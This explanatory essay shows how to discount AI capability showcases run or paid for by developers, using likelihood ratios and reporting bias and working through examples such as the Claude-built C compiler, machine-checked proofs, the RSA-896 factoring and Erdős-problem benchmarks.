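# How to weigh AI capability demonstrations run or subsidized by the developer

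## What a developer-subsidized showcase is and why its source matters

In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* described how 16 copies of the AI model Claude spent two weeks writing a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run, without active supervision. The resulting 100,000-line compiler can build the Linux operating system. Carlini is a researcher at Anthropic, which develops and sells Claude, and the project used just under $20,000 worth of his employer's product.

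A showcase project is a publicized piece of work done with an AI system whose developer, or someone tied to that developer, chose, ran or paid for the work. A tie is any link between the person reporting a result and the developer, whether employment, ownership, payment, free credits, early access or partnership. A subsidy is a resource the developer supplies below market price, such as model usage, computing, unreleased models or help from its staff. A discount is a reduction in how much a result changes a belief or estimate, made because of how someone produced or selected the result.

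Few outsiders will spend $20,000 on a compiler that nobody needs, so the developer's account may be nearly all the evidence there is for a while. It can also be the best evidence. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger who had tried the same model before its release, still called Carlini's compiler the most convincing story so far about what the model could do (Willison, 2026). Readers who ignore sources tied to the developer lose that information, but those who take them at face value will tend to expect too much of the next user's project.

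### Kinds of tie

Employment is the closest tie, and it affects the employee's freedom to announce a result as well as their enthusiasm. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician on Anthropic's technical staff, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Golden (2026) reported in *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* that Alpöge had the proof late on a Sunday, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive about his "ability to announce", and published that Friday, a day after the company's stock market debut. The delay doesn't look like salesmanship, since publishing the day before the debut would have been better publicity, but a mathematician at a university would not have needed to seek such permission.

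A showcase can also come from a company the developer owns. Anthropic bought Bun, which makes a tool for running JavaScript programs, in December 2025, and Bun's founder later had Claude rewrite the tool in another programming language.

A developer can also pay a researcher who is not on its staff. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. Liao is at the University of California, Berkeley, and is also a paid contractor at OpenAI. Shan works at OpenAI, and Chatterji is at both OpenAI and Duke University. A study can have several kinds of ties to a developer at once, and in this one all the scientists studied also had free access to ChatGPT.

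Free credits and early access connect far more people to developers than salaries do. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* promised 100,000 researchers free use of its best models, along with training and specialist help, as part of a commitment of more than $250 million to outside research. By November, OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists* had doubled the number to 200,000. Anthropic opened 10,000 seats for scientists in August, free or at $15 a month, and offers up to $50,000 in credits per project through its separate AI for Science programme. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, offers up to $20,000 in credits, technical support and early access to new models through Kimi for Science.

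Anthropic gives people who maintain widely used open-source software six months of its Claude Ultra subscription. *Codex for Open Source* (Willison, 2026) describes OpenAI's equivalent offer of six months on a plan that then cost $200 a month. OpenAI also offers a smaller subsidy of up to $1,000 in what its *Researcher Access Program FAQ* calls "subsidized API access", which can be used only on models that anyone can pay to use.

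How each programme picks its recipients matters more for interpreting the results than how much it gives them. OpenAI received more than 13,000 applications for its first round and chose winners by lottery from the eligible ones. It planned to fill the November round first-come, first-served. Anthropic scores applications to AI for Science and chooses at its sole discretion. Under the rules, Anthropic may also use recipients' names and photographs in advertising, and recipients must take part in surveys and interviews. Moonshot reserves longer and deeper support for teams it considers outstanding. A lottery winner's result is a fair guide to what other applicants could do, but hand-picked teams represent only teams selected in the same way. Where early success brings more support, the best-known results will tend to come from the people with the most help.

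Under its rules, Anthropic doesn't ask recipients for a favourable report, but free access is still a tie to the developer. US advertising law also treats it as one. *Disclosure of material connections* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2025) covers free or discounted products and early access, whether or not the seller wants an endorsement in return. A tie alone doesn't show that a report is biased. Willison, for example, disclosed his preview access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, then wrote that he was having trouble finding tasks they could do and their predecessors couldn't.

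The unpaid enthusiast is furthest from the developer and, strictly speaking, has no tie to it. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Michael Rubinstein (2026), a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, recounts that within two days of Alpöge's announcement he had checked the proof on his university's servers and drafted a 265-page guide to it with the help of Claude and two rival systems. But more than 200,000 free seats are on offer, so a reader often can't tell whether an academic user has one. Enthusiasm can also bias a report when no money is involved. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026) quotes Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, who said of the scientists in OpenAI's study that people are bad at judging their own productivity and that AI enthusiasts are worse.

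### How much a report should move a belief

Nobody outside Anthropic watched the agents write the compiler, so outsiders have to rely on a report. How strongly the report supports a claim depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 means the report is equally probable either way and should not change anyone's confidence in the claim.

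Suppose a reader wonders whether a new model can usually finish a certain kind of large programming job, and starts out thinking there is one chance in four that it can. Put as odds, that is 1 to 3. It helps to picture 400 models, of which 100 are capable in this sense and 300 are not. An impartial laboratory gives each model one job and publishes the outcome whatever it is. Say that capable models succeed 80% of the time and the others 20%. The laboratory will then report success for 80 of the capable models and 60 of the rest. Success is four times as probable for a capable model, so the likelihood ratio is 4, and the rule for updating is a single multiplication:

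new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Odds of 1 to 3 become 4 to 3, or about 57%.

If each model's developer instead runs the test on four separate jobs and announces any success, nearly all of the 100 capable models will succeed at least once. A weak model fails all four jobs about 41% of the time (0.8⁴), so developers will also announce successes for about 177 of the 300 weak models. The likelihood ratio drops from 4 to about 1.7, and the probability that a model with an announced success is capable drops from 57% to 36%.

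That gap is the discount, and it applies even though every announcement in the example was true. The reader was right to raise their estimate from 25%, but only to 36%.

The numbers are invented, and the ratio depends as much on the claim as on the source. If the reader only wanted to know whether the model had ever finished such a job, the developer's announcement would be strong evidence, because it could be wrong only through error or fraud.

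### How a tied source can mislead

In the example, the developer made more attempts than it announced. Real showcases can mislead in three ways. The developer may have done the work differently from how other people would, chosen an unusual case, or described it selectively or in flattering words. Each problem needs a different correction, so it helps to consider them separately.

Carlini wrote that most of his effort went into the tests, environment and feedback around Claude, which engineers call a harness. When the agents tried to compile Linux, they got stuck because they were all fixing the same bug and overwriting one another's changes. He solved this by building a new test system that used GCC, an established compiler, as a known-good reference. A customer who types in "write me a compiler" gets none of this. Some customers don't get the same model either. Anthropic limits academic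 biologists and chemists to its Opus-class models and is only starting to give life scientists access to stronger ones.

The amount of human guidance behind similar headlines can vary just as widely. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) repeats *Quanta Magazine*'s contrast between Alpöge's months of expert-guided work with Claude and the 377 mathematical results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

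Developers also choose which cases to show. Carlini wanted to find the limit of what models can "just barely achieve", which is a good reason to pick a compiler but gives little reason to treat it as typical. Compilers also have large test suites available, so the agents could always check their progress, whereas much office work has no equivalent. Developers can choose from a larger pool of cases when they run credit programmes. Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* mentions "hundreds of projects" that the company's grants have supported. When Anthropic widened the programme in August, it used two projects to illustrate the kind of work it had in mind: progress on the Riemann zeta function and protein design.

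The source also affects how a result is presented. Carlini opens by saying that the compiler builds Linux on three families of processor. Further down, in a frank list of limitations, he explains that on x86, the family found in most PCs, the compiler relies on GCC for part of the start-up code, and that he made the demonstration video with GCC's assembler and linker. A reader who stops early, or who sees only someone else's summary, comes away with a stronger claim than Carlini made.

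OpenAI's study of scientists shows the same drift. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time* (2026) reports the widely repeated finding and rightly keeps the word "estimate" in its headline. The figure rests on participants' own guesses about how long the same work would have taken without AI. According to 许, the researchers questioned only 251 of the 1,819 scientists, and about 45% of respondents said they had to spend time afterwards checking or correcting the model. The paper's abstract omits that percentage but reports that 98% expect AI to speed up discovery in their field.

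All of this can happen without anyone lying. Engineers use the best tools they have. People pick problems they find interesting and think they might solve, and they write up what worked because there is seldom much to write about what didn't. Scientists who apply for free AI tend to like AI already, so even a fair lottery selects from enthusiasts. Checking whether the author is honest, which is most readers' first instinct, therefore does little to rule out this kind of selection.

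A source tied to the developer may also know things that an outsider can't. Carlini had given the same compiler task to each earlier model in the series, so he could report that the first Opus 4 models barely produced a working compiler, and that Opus 4.5 passed large test suites but couldn't compile any big real project. He also tried hard to fix the remaining faults in the new compiler and mostly failed, which led him to conclude that it was close to the limit of the model's abilities. An outsider with only the finished code would have had to guess at this. No independent economist can read half a million private ChatGPT messages either, and OpenAI's own team read them only through an automatic classifier, to protect the scientists' privacy.

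Admissions against the developer's interest deserve particular attention. Carlini wrote that his compiler, with all optimizations enabled, produced less efficient code than GCC with all of them disabled. An Anthropic employee has little reason to write that unless it is true, so the statement is strong evidence, perhaps stronger than the same remark from a rival. A few harmless concessions can make the rest of a report more persuasive, but this one is not harmless, because efficient output is much of what people want from a compiler.

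### Discounting and dismissing

Discounting a report means using a likelihood ratio closer to 1 than its face value suggests, while dismissing it means setting the ratio at exactly 1, as if the developer would have published the same thing whether or not the system worked. That strong assumption is seldom right for a showcase that leaves behind something other people can inspect. Anthropic published the compiler's source code, and within weeks Chris Lattner, who created the compiler toolkit LLVM and the programming language Swift, had reviewed it. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports that he was generally impressed.

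Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that designs algorithms, in 2025. Huan Sun of Ohio State University told reporters she would take the results with a grain of salt until a broader community had tested the system, according to Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*. Outsiders could not test it then. Google Cloud has since moved AlphaEvolve from an invitation-only preview to general sale, so they now can, and how much readers discount DeepMind's results should depend on what those tests find.

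Outside confirmation of the Riemann hypothesis proof took a single day. There were good reasons for suspicion. Alpöge worked for the developer and had used its own model, the company had made its stock market debut the day before, and no human had read the proof's 17 million lines. But he had written the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the outside experts who maintain Lean's mathematical library certified that the code proved the right statement. Dozens of people had compiled it, and several independently written checkers had accepted it. After that, readers no longer had to consider Alpöge's employer when judging whether the theorem was true. His employer still matters for questions that Lean cannot check, such as how many other famous problems he and Claude had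 tried without success, and how much of the argument was Claude's. The main evidence for Claude's share is still Alpöge's own word that Claude "far outpaced" him near the finish.

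## Separating the claims inside one demonstration

The Riemann proof needed no discount as mathematics, but Alpöge's account of Claude's share in it did. Most showcases bundle claims together like this. The first step in weighing one is therefore to write down each claim a reader might take from it, and then judge each on its own evidence. There are six kinds to look for:

1. Existence: the system did the thing at least once. To test this, examine or run what the system produced.
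2. Reliability: the system does this kind of thing at a stated rate. Testing that takes a count of every attempt, including the failures.
3. Autonomy: the system worked with no more than a stated amount of human help. The test is a full record of the run, including the preparation.
4. Cost: a stated sum is enough to get the result. Check it against a bill that covers people's time and failed runs as well as model usage.
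5. Generality: the system can do other tasks that look about as hard. To find out, try it on tasks that somebody else chose.
6. Usefulness: the product is worth having. The test is whether people who need such a product prefer it to what they already use.

RSA-896 is a 270-digit challenge number, the product of two large primes that were unknown until September 2026. In *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) published both primes, which he had found with Claude. A laptop can multiply them in well under a second, and a reader can check the last three digits by hand. The primes end in 919 and 489, whose product is 449,391, and RSA-896 also ends in 391. Weis works for Anthropic, but anyone can check the multiplication, so his employment is no reason to discount the claim that these are the factors.

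But the primes don't show how he found them. Sixteen days earlier, another researcher had factored a smaller challenge number, RSA-260, and his post about it, which mentioned "good old pencil and paper", went viral. Hall, in *What’s the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*, asked whether pencil and paper were really all that researcher had used, though the factors would be equally correct either way.

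Readers have to rely on accounts of the work for the other claims about RSA-896. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on graphics processors, which is a narrower feat than finding a new way to factor numbers. The job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, or roughly 1,100 processors running at once. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) says these machines were idle. Renting them at, say, $2 an hour each would have cost more than $500,000. Ivezic also argues that RSA-2048, a key size in common use, is still out of reach for conventional computers, so the result doesn't extend to the keys most people depend on.

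### Results that anyone can check

A machine-checked proof is like a pair of prime factors in this respect. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about a logic problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether n yes-or-no variables can be set to meet every condition on a given list, where each condition involves three of the variables. Trying every setting takes up to 2^n steps. According to the hypothesis, which dates from 1999, every algorithm still needs exponential time on the hardest cases, at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero.

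*The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two theorists, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as 2 raised to a multiple of n × (log log n)/√(log n), leaving out smaller factors. The fraction shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually drops below cn for any constant c > 0, and the hypothesis is false.

OpenAI also published a proof in Lean, but people still had to check that the definitions in the code matched ordinary 3-SAT and ordinary running time. That is a separate job from checking the derivation (Popular AI, 2026, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*). Szeider examined the Lean statement the day after the announcement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, though with a somewhat weaker running-time bound than the one in OpenAI's manuscript (*OpenAI's claimed refutation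 of ETH*).

Either bound is enough to refute the hypothesis, but the machine check covers only the weaker one. A strict reader would discount only the sharper bound, treating it as a theorem awaiting ordinary review. The distinction hardly matters for the hypothesis itself. Within two days, Anthropic released its own paper, and the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each posted simpler proofs. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported a simpler refutation.

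As with the Riemann proof, none of this is evidence about autonomy, cost or success rate. The Lean file would still compile if OpenAI's staff had coached the AI for a year, or if the AI had failed a thousand times first, so its likelihood ratio for those claims is 1.

A correct theorem may also have no practical use. Szeider, who works at TU Wien, calculated that the algorithm in OpenAI's manuscript does more than try every possibility only when a problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. On any input that fits in a computer's memory, the algorithm is an exhaustive search, so it doesn't help a company that uses 3-SAT software to plan its deliveries. The result still matters a great deal to theorists, because they had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard, and those arguments can no longer rely on it.

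OpenAI's release of mathematical results earlier that month showed the gap between existence and reliability. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that the AI solved 372 major open problems, but under 10% of the problems it was given. The list shows that the AI can solve famous problems, but someone with one particular problem of that kind should expect it to fail, unless there is some reason to think the problem is easier than the rest. A rate below 10% is still remarkable on problems that no one else had solved, and a reader can interpret it only by considering how difficult the tasks were.

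Easily checked results also tend to come from tasks that suit AI. Carlini wrote of his compiler project that the software that checked Claude's work had to be "nearly perfect", since Claude would otherwise solve the wrong problem. Lean provides that kind of check for mathematical proofs, and multiplication provides it for factorizations. So the check that lets outsiders confirm a result may also have helped the system reach it.

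### Best-case and average performance

*Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, distinguishes average performance, which benchmarks measure over dozens or hundreds of tasks, from best-case performance. Best-case performance is what an AI agent can accomplish with enough resources and people to help it past incidental obstacles such as CAPTCHAs. The paper counts the C compiler among its examples of "open-world evaluations", which are long, realistic tasks that researchers run once or a few times and judge largely by reading through what the agent did. At $20,000 a run, such a task is too expensive to repeat hundreds of times to get an average.

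A single success proves that a system can perform that well at its best, but it is much weaker evidence of how well the system performs on average. Suppose a reader has no idea how often a system succeeds at a type of task and treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally probable. One success in one fair attempt raises the reader's average estimate from 50% to 67%, but leaves a one in four chance that the true rate is below half. Ten successes in ten attempts would cut that chance to about 1 in 2,000. This weakness comes from the sample size, so it would remain even if a scrupulous outsider ran the test. Any unreported attempts make the evidence weaker still.

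One failure lowers an estimate of a system's average performance about as much as one success raises it, but it barely changes an estimate of the system's best performance, because another try or a better harness might have worked. Showing that a task is beyond a system takes repeated attempts by someone well equipped to succeed. Carlini's struggle with the 16-bit code that starts Linux on a PC is a fair example. Claude's compiler could produce such code, but the output was more than 60 kilobytes, Linux allows only 32, and the project never solved this problem.

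Whether a reader needs evidence of a single success or of average performance depends on the decision. In their first experiment, Kapoor and colleagues had an agent build a simple iPhone app and take it through Apple's review. The agent succeeded but made two errors, one of which required a person to step in. One success was enough reason to warn Apple that agents might soon submit thousands of spam apps, and the researchers did so a month before publishing. A firm deciding whether to hand its app releases to an agent would need to know how well the agent performs on average. Average performance can lag well behind what an agent can do once. Several of the same researchers found in earlier work that agents' scores had improved much faster than their consistency.

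### The C compiler, claim by claim

Most software falls between a checked proof and an anecdote. Outsiders can run it and see that it does certain things, but no number of successful runs shows that it is correct on every input. Carlini's compiler is a good example because he published the code with a candid account, and programmers argued about it at length on the discussion site Hacker News.

His existence claim went beyond Linux. He reported that the compiler could also build several other large programs, including the database PostgreSQL and the video software FFmpeg, that it could compile and run the game Doom, and that it passed 99% of most compiler test suites. One Hacker News user tried to reproduce the Linux build. The first attempt quickly ran into errors, and another user suggested that the Linux version might be too new. With version 6.9, the one Carlini had named, the build succeeded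 for RISC-V processors but stopped with many errors for 64-bit PCs.

At least one of those errors was in the start-up code, where Carlini had already said that his compiler relies on GCC. Others may come from a difference in set-up, since he had put a lot of effort into build scripts. The outside attempt therefore confirms the claim for RISC-V, while the claim for the PC version depends more on his own account. The user who hit the errors still called the result "very impressive".

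Other commenters objected that a compiler which sometimes needs another compiler isn't finished, and one called the announcement a misrepresentation. Another, who had spent nearly a decade at Google getting the Clang compiler to build Linux, called it "a really cool project" and listed correctness and speed as the remaining milestones. The two don't disagree about any fact, but the Clang engineer was judging whether Claude had passed a known milestone, while the critic was judging whether it had built a self-sufficient product.

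There is little evidence about reliability. Carlini described one successful project with the newest model and did not give a success rate. He wanted to prepare for what models "will reliably achieve in the future", which implies that they couldn't yet build such a compiler reliably. A Hacker News user complained that a customer could spend $20,000 and get "a pile of nonsense". Another replied that the tests would show trouble long before the money ran out. That is a fair point about the size of the loss, but it doesn't make success more likely. A third user said that the same family of models had failed that day to tidy up a messy piece of web code. The same system could produce both Carlini's success and this failure, so neither establishes how often it succeeds.

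Some coverage made the autonomy claim stronger than it was in Carlini's account. Carlini wrote that the agents worked "without active human intervention", which was true in the narrow sense that a simple loop started a new session whenever one ended and each agent picked its own next task. But he also specified some of the compiler's internal design and kept changing the environment as problems appeared. Near the end, for instance, Claude often broke old features while adding new ones, so he built a system that stopped it from submitting such changes. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) kept the qualification in its headline, while the headline of Analytics Vidhya's *Claude Agents Just Built a Fully Functioning C Compiler* ended with "With Zero Human Input".

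Some sceptics overstated Carlini's role. One Hacker News user wrote that he had in effect written the compiler himself by telling Claude exactly what to do, but by Carlini's account he gave no detailed instructions on how to carry out the design. It is more accurate to say that Claude wrote the code alone for long stretches, in an environment that an expert kept fixing. Only Carlini, or someone with the project's logs, could establish how much fixing he did, so this is among the claims, of the six, that depend most on trusting the source.

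The figure of just under $20,000 covers the 2 billion tokens (fragments of text) that Claude read and the 140 million that it wrote, and works out to about 20 cents per line of code. Carlini called it a fraction of what he would have cost, and there is no particular reason to doubt him. But the figure leaves out his own time and that of the eight colleagues he thanked by name and the many others he didn't name. It also leaves out the test suites, which other people had written over many years. When the Google veteran marvelled at the price, another Hacker News user asked how much of that near-decade at Google had gone into writing the tests that Claude got for free.

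A buyer also has to pay for failures. If each attempt costs the same, the expected cost of a success is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate, so if one attempt in four succeeded, a working compiler would cost $80,000. But the cost of a first attempt can also overstate the cost of a success. The iPhone app that Kapoor and colleagues commissioned cost about $1,000, but development and submission accounted for only $25. The agent spent nearly all the rest checking whether Apple had approved the app.

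Hacker News users argued about whether the result would generalize. Several pointed out that a C compiler has unusually exact specifications and many public examples to imitate, in addition to its ready-made tests. One proposed a harder trial in which Claude would write the compiler in J, an obscure programming language in which it would find no compiler to imitate. Another replied that only two existing compilers can compile Linux and that neither is written in Rust, the language Claude used, so there was less to copy than the critics supposed. Claude also had trouble with the assembler, a companion program that turns the compiler's output into machine code. One user guessed that the assembler lacked a comparable set of tests. If so, Claude's trouble is weak evidence that its ability depends on good tests, but users also disagreed about how easy assemblers are to write.

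The same worry lay behind a dispute over the word "clean-room". Carlini used it because Claude had no internet access during the work. Critics on Hacker News objected that Claude had learned from the source code of existing compilers during training and could compare its work with GCC. One noted that a clean-room copy, in the traditional sense, may use the older product's output but not its source code. By that definition, the comparison with GCC was legitimate and the training was the problem. The dispute matters to a reader who wants to know how Claude would do on a program that nobody has written before, but it has no bearing on whether the compiler works.

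Nobody needs this compiler as a product, because GCC is free and produces faster programs. Carlini said it was not a drop-in replacement for a real compiler, and that the quality of its code was reasonable but nowhere near an expert's. But he had designed the project to test the model, and it was useful for that. Chris Lattner, in a review summarized by Willison (2026), drew the lesson for programmers that AI automates writing code, which makes designing and maintaining software more important.

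The tie to Anthropic matters very differently from one claim to the next:

| Claim | What supports it | What limits it | How much the source matters | Fair reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence: Claude wrote a compiler that builds Linux | Public code; an outside user built Linux for RISC-V | GCC's help on PCs; the same user's PC build failed | Little for RISC-V, somewhat more for PCs | Established for RISC-V; probable for PCs, with GCC's help |
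| Reliability: Claude can usually do this | One successful project | No success rate; earlier models fell short | A great deal | Open |
| Autonomy: Claude did it without human help | Agents chose their own tasks and ran in a loop | An expert built and kept adjusting the tests and harness | A great deal | True of most of the coding, false of the project as a whole |
| Cost: about $20,000 | A precise figure for model usage | Leaves out staff time, existing tests and any failed runs | Moderately | Sound for usage, too low for the whole project |
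| Generality: Claude can build other large programs | The compiler is big and complex | Unusually good specifications, examples and tests | Moderately; outsiders can try other tasks | Plausible where tests are as good, weak elsewhere |
| Usefulness: the compiler is worth using | It builds many real programs | Slower output than GCC's, which is free | Little; anyone can try it | Poor as a product, valuable as a test of the model |

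## Estimating the attempts that were not reported

Carlini's compiler may have been the only project of that size that anyone at Anthropic tried, or colleagues may have tried 30 others that failed and that nobody reported. A claim about reliability means little without the denominator, which is the number of attempts behind a publicized success, reported or not. Readers usually have to estimate it because people tend to announce their successes and not their failures, a habit known as reporting bias.

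### How selection weakens a success

Suppose a system succeeds at a certain kind of task with probability p each time, and the outcome of one attempt doesn't affect the next. It fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that its developer has at least one success to announce is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The table compares a weak system that succeeds 2% of the time with a strong one that succeeds 50% of the time. The likelihood ratio is the strong system's chance divided by the weak one's.

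| Attempts made | Weak system succeeds at least once | Strong system succeeds at least once | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 50% | 25 |
| 5 | 9.6% | 96.9% | about 10 |
| 20 | 33% | almost 100% | about 3 |
| 100 | 87% | almost 100% | about 1.15 |

One success in one random attempt favours the strong system by 25 to 1, which should move a reader from 50% to 96% confidence that the system is strong. If the developer made five attempts and showed the best, the ratio is still about 10 to 1, and the reader should end up at 91%. After 100 attempts, the ratio is only about 1.15 to 1, and the reader should end up at 54%. The success provides almost no evidence only if there were dozens of hidden failures, so a reader who dismisses it because the developer probably tried a few times is overreacting.

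The discount for unreported attempts becomes large after far fewer attempts when both systems are good. A single success favours a system with an 80% success rate over one with a 50% rate by only 1.6 to 1. The best of five attempts favours it by 1.03 to 1, which barely distinguishes the two.

A reader who doesn't know how many attempts the developer made should average each system's chance of success over the plausible numbers of attempts, then divide the strong system's average by the weak one's. If 1, 5 and 100 attempts seem equally likely, the weak system has a 33% chance of at least one success to announce and the strong one has an 82% chance, for a ratio of about 2.5. Averaging the three ratios instead would give 12, which is far too high because it ignores that a success from a weak system is itself a sign that the developer made many attempts.

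### The theory of selected evidence

*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, illustrates the problem with a coin that is equally likely to land heads two-thirds of the time or one-third of the time. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully says that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If the speaker had decided beforehand to report those three flips whatever they showed, each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, bringing them to 8 to 1. But if the speaker reports every head and no tails, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that the coin favours tails.

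A developer who announces ten solved problems might have given the AI 12 problems or 4,000. The announcement would be the same either way, so the reader has to ask how the developer decided which results to report.

Paul Milgrom's economics paper *Good News and Bad News* (1981) models a seller who knows how good a product is and can prove it. The seller can't lie but can stay silent. Suppose AI systems have success rates of 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%, all equally common, and buyers assume that a silent developer's system is average, at 50%. Every developer with a rate above 50% will then publish it. The remaining rates, from 10% to 50%, average 30%, so developers at 40% and 50% will publish too. This repeats until only the developers at 10% have nothing to gain by publishing, and buyers should therefore assume that a silent developer's system has the lowest rate.

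The argument holds only if buyers know that the seller has the information, the seller can easily prove what it discloses, and buyers notice silence and hold it against the seller. AI showcases often fail all of these conditions. An engineer who ran one big project has no success rate to publish. It is hard to prove how many attempts a company made, or even to agree on whether an afternoon of abandoned work counts as one. Publishing the failures may also reveal something about an unreleased model. And if the public applauds a success anyway, the developer loses nothing by not reporting the failures.

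Relaxing just the first condition makes a big difference. If half the developers in the example never counted their attempts, and buyers know this, developers with rates of 50% or more will still publish, while those at 40% or below can stay silent and be mistaken for developers that have nothing to publish. The average rate among silent developers is then about 42%, so silence still suggests a lower rate, but only slightly lower.

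Selection can make evidence more informative. *Strategic Sample Selection* (2021), by the economists Alfredo Di Tillio, Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen, compares the best results from a larger pool with the same number of random results. When luck follows a bell curve, a decision-maker who knows the size of the pool learns more from the best results. The best of many draws from a bell curve varies less than a single draw does, so a reader who subtracts the expected boost from selection gets a more precise estimate. When the upper tail is heavier, the best result may depend more on one extremely lucky draw, and selection makes the evidence less informative.

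The general condition for whether selection helps or harms uses the reverse hazard rate, which is the probability density at a given result divided by the chance of a result no higher than that. Selection always helps if the ratio of a better system's reverse hazard rate to a worse one's rises with the result, and always harms if the ratio falls.

A pass-or-fail task can show the same effect. If one system solves 1% of very hard problems and another solves 0.01%, a single random attempt will almost certainly fail for both, so a reader learns almost nothing from it. But if both developers make 100 attempts and everyone knows it, the better system will succeed at least once 63% of the time and the worse one only 1% of the time. For problems this hard, making many attempts is a good test as long as the developer says how many there were.

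### Counting attempts in mathematics

Mathematics offers the best evidence of how many attempts there can be for each reported success, because several groups have counted them. Much of the counting concerns problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists more than 1,200 of these problems on a website he started in 2023, and about 650 were still open in August 2026.

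Terence Tao (2026), a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, warned in a post on 17 January that reporting bias was distorting people's view of AI on Erdős problems. He wrote that people whose tool makes no progress have little reason to report it, and that such reports are less likely to go viral. He recommended a database in which Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven record both successes and failures. According to the database, the true success rate was "a percentage point or two". With over 600 problems open, even that rate yields roughly 6 to 12 solutions, which Tao called impressively large, although the solved problems were mostly easy. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported the database alongside a new success, so readers could, unusually, compare successes with attempts.

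The numerator, the count of successes, needs checking too. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* cautions that AI had several times "solved" a problem whose solution was already in print. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes one such case from Christmas 2025. Kevin Barreto posted what he and fellow enthusiast Liam Price believed was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved on its own, and within hours another user found that Erdős had settled it himself in 1977. Tao also pointed out that a problem may stay open for 50 years because nobody seriously tried it.

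Google DeepMind has also published how many problems its systems attempted. In January a team it led ran its Gemini model on 700 conjectures listed as open and reported solving four and finding forgotten solutions to nine more. That is a success rate of 0.6%, or 1.9% if finding an old solution counts. In May a second DeepMind team announced that its agent had resolved 9 of 353 Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars each. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) found that those nine were formal statements covering seven problems, of which the agent had unambiguously resolved four. This lowers the rate from 2.5% to nearer 1%.

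Tom Adamczewski works at Epoch AI, a research organization that tests AI models. He and Bloom begin with four weaknesses in most of the evidence about AI and research mathematics, which Tao described in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. The first is reporting bias, which makes announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". Second, developers often don't disclose how many attempts they made or what these cost. Third, it is unclear how much human mathematicians guided the work, and fourth, how much of each solution was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add a fifth, that nobody systematically gives different models the same problems.

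Their benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, is designed to avoid these weaknesses. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and that he considered the most interesting and difficult on his site. A human solution to any of them had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and must write a proof or disproof in Lean that passes an automatic checker. The model has no human help or internet access, but it can search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers.

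GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that Epoch AI tested before its release, solved 2 of the 68, or 3%. The other four models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, solved none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture, the oldest on the list, which Erdős posed in 1931. Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count it because it cost $405 at the model's actual prices, although it would have raised the score from 2 to 3. Epoch AI published the 66 failures even though it had early access to the model.

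Two successes in 68 attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 10% on problems like these, and a model that scored zero could still have a rate of 4%. The benchmark therefore shows that Astra can solve such problems, but it is only weak evidence that Astra is better at them than the other four models.

The score probably also understates how good Astra is at mathematics, since a model may find an argument but run out of money while putting it into Lean. In an extreme example from Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), OpenAI's disproof of another Erdős conjecture, about distances between points in a plane, took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose but 1.2 million lines in Lean.

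Epoch AI gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, and reported them separately. These brought the total solved to 5 of the 68 conjectures. All attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official run. Astra solved one conjecture in all six attempts and another in all four. It solved the other three in two of four attempts, one of three and one of three. It made 172 attempts on another 56 conjectures and solved none of them.

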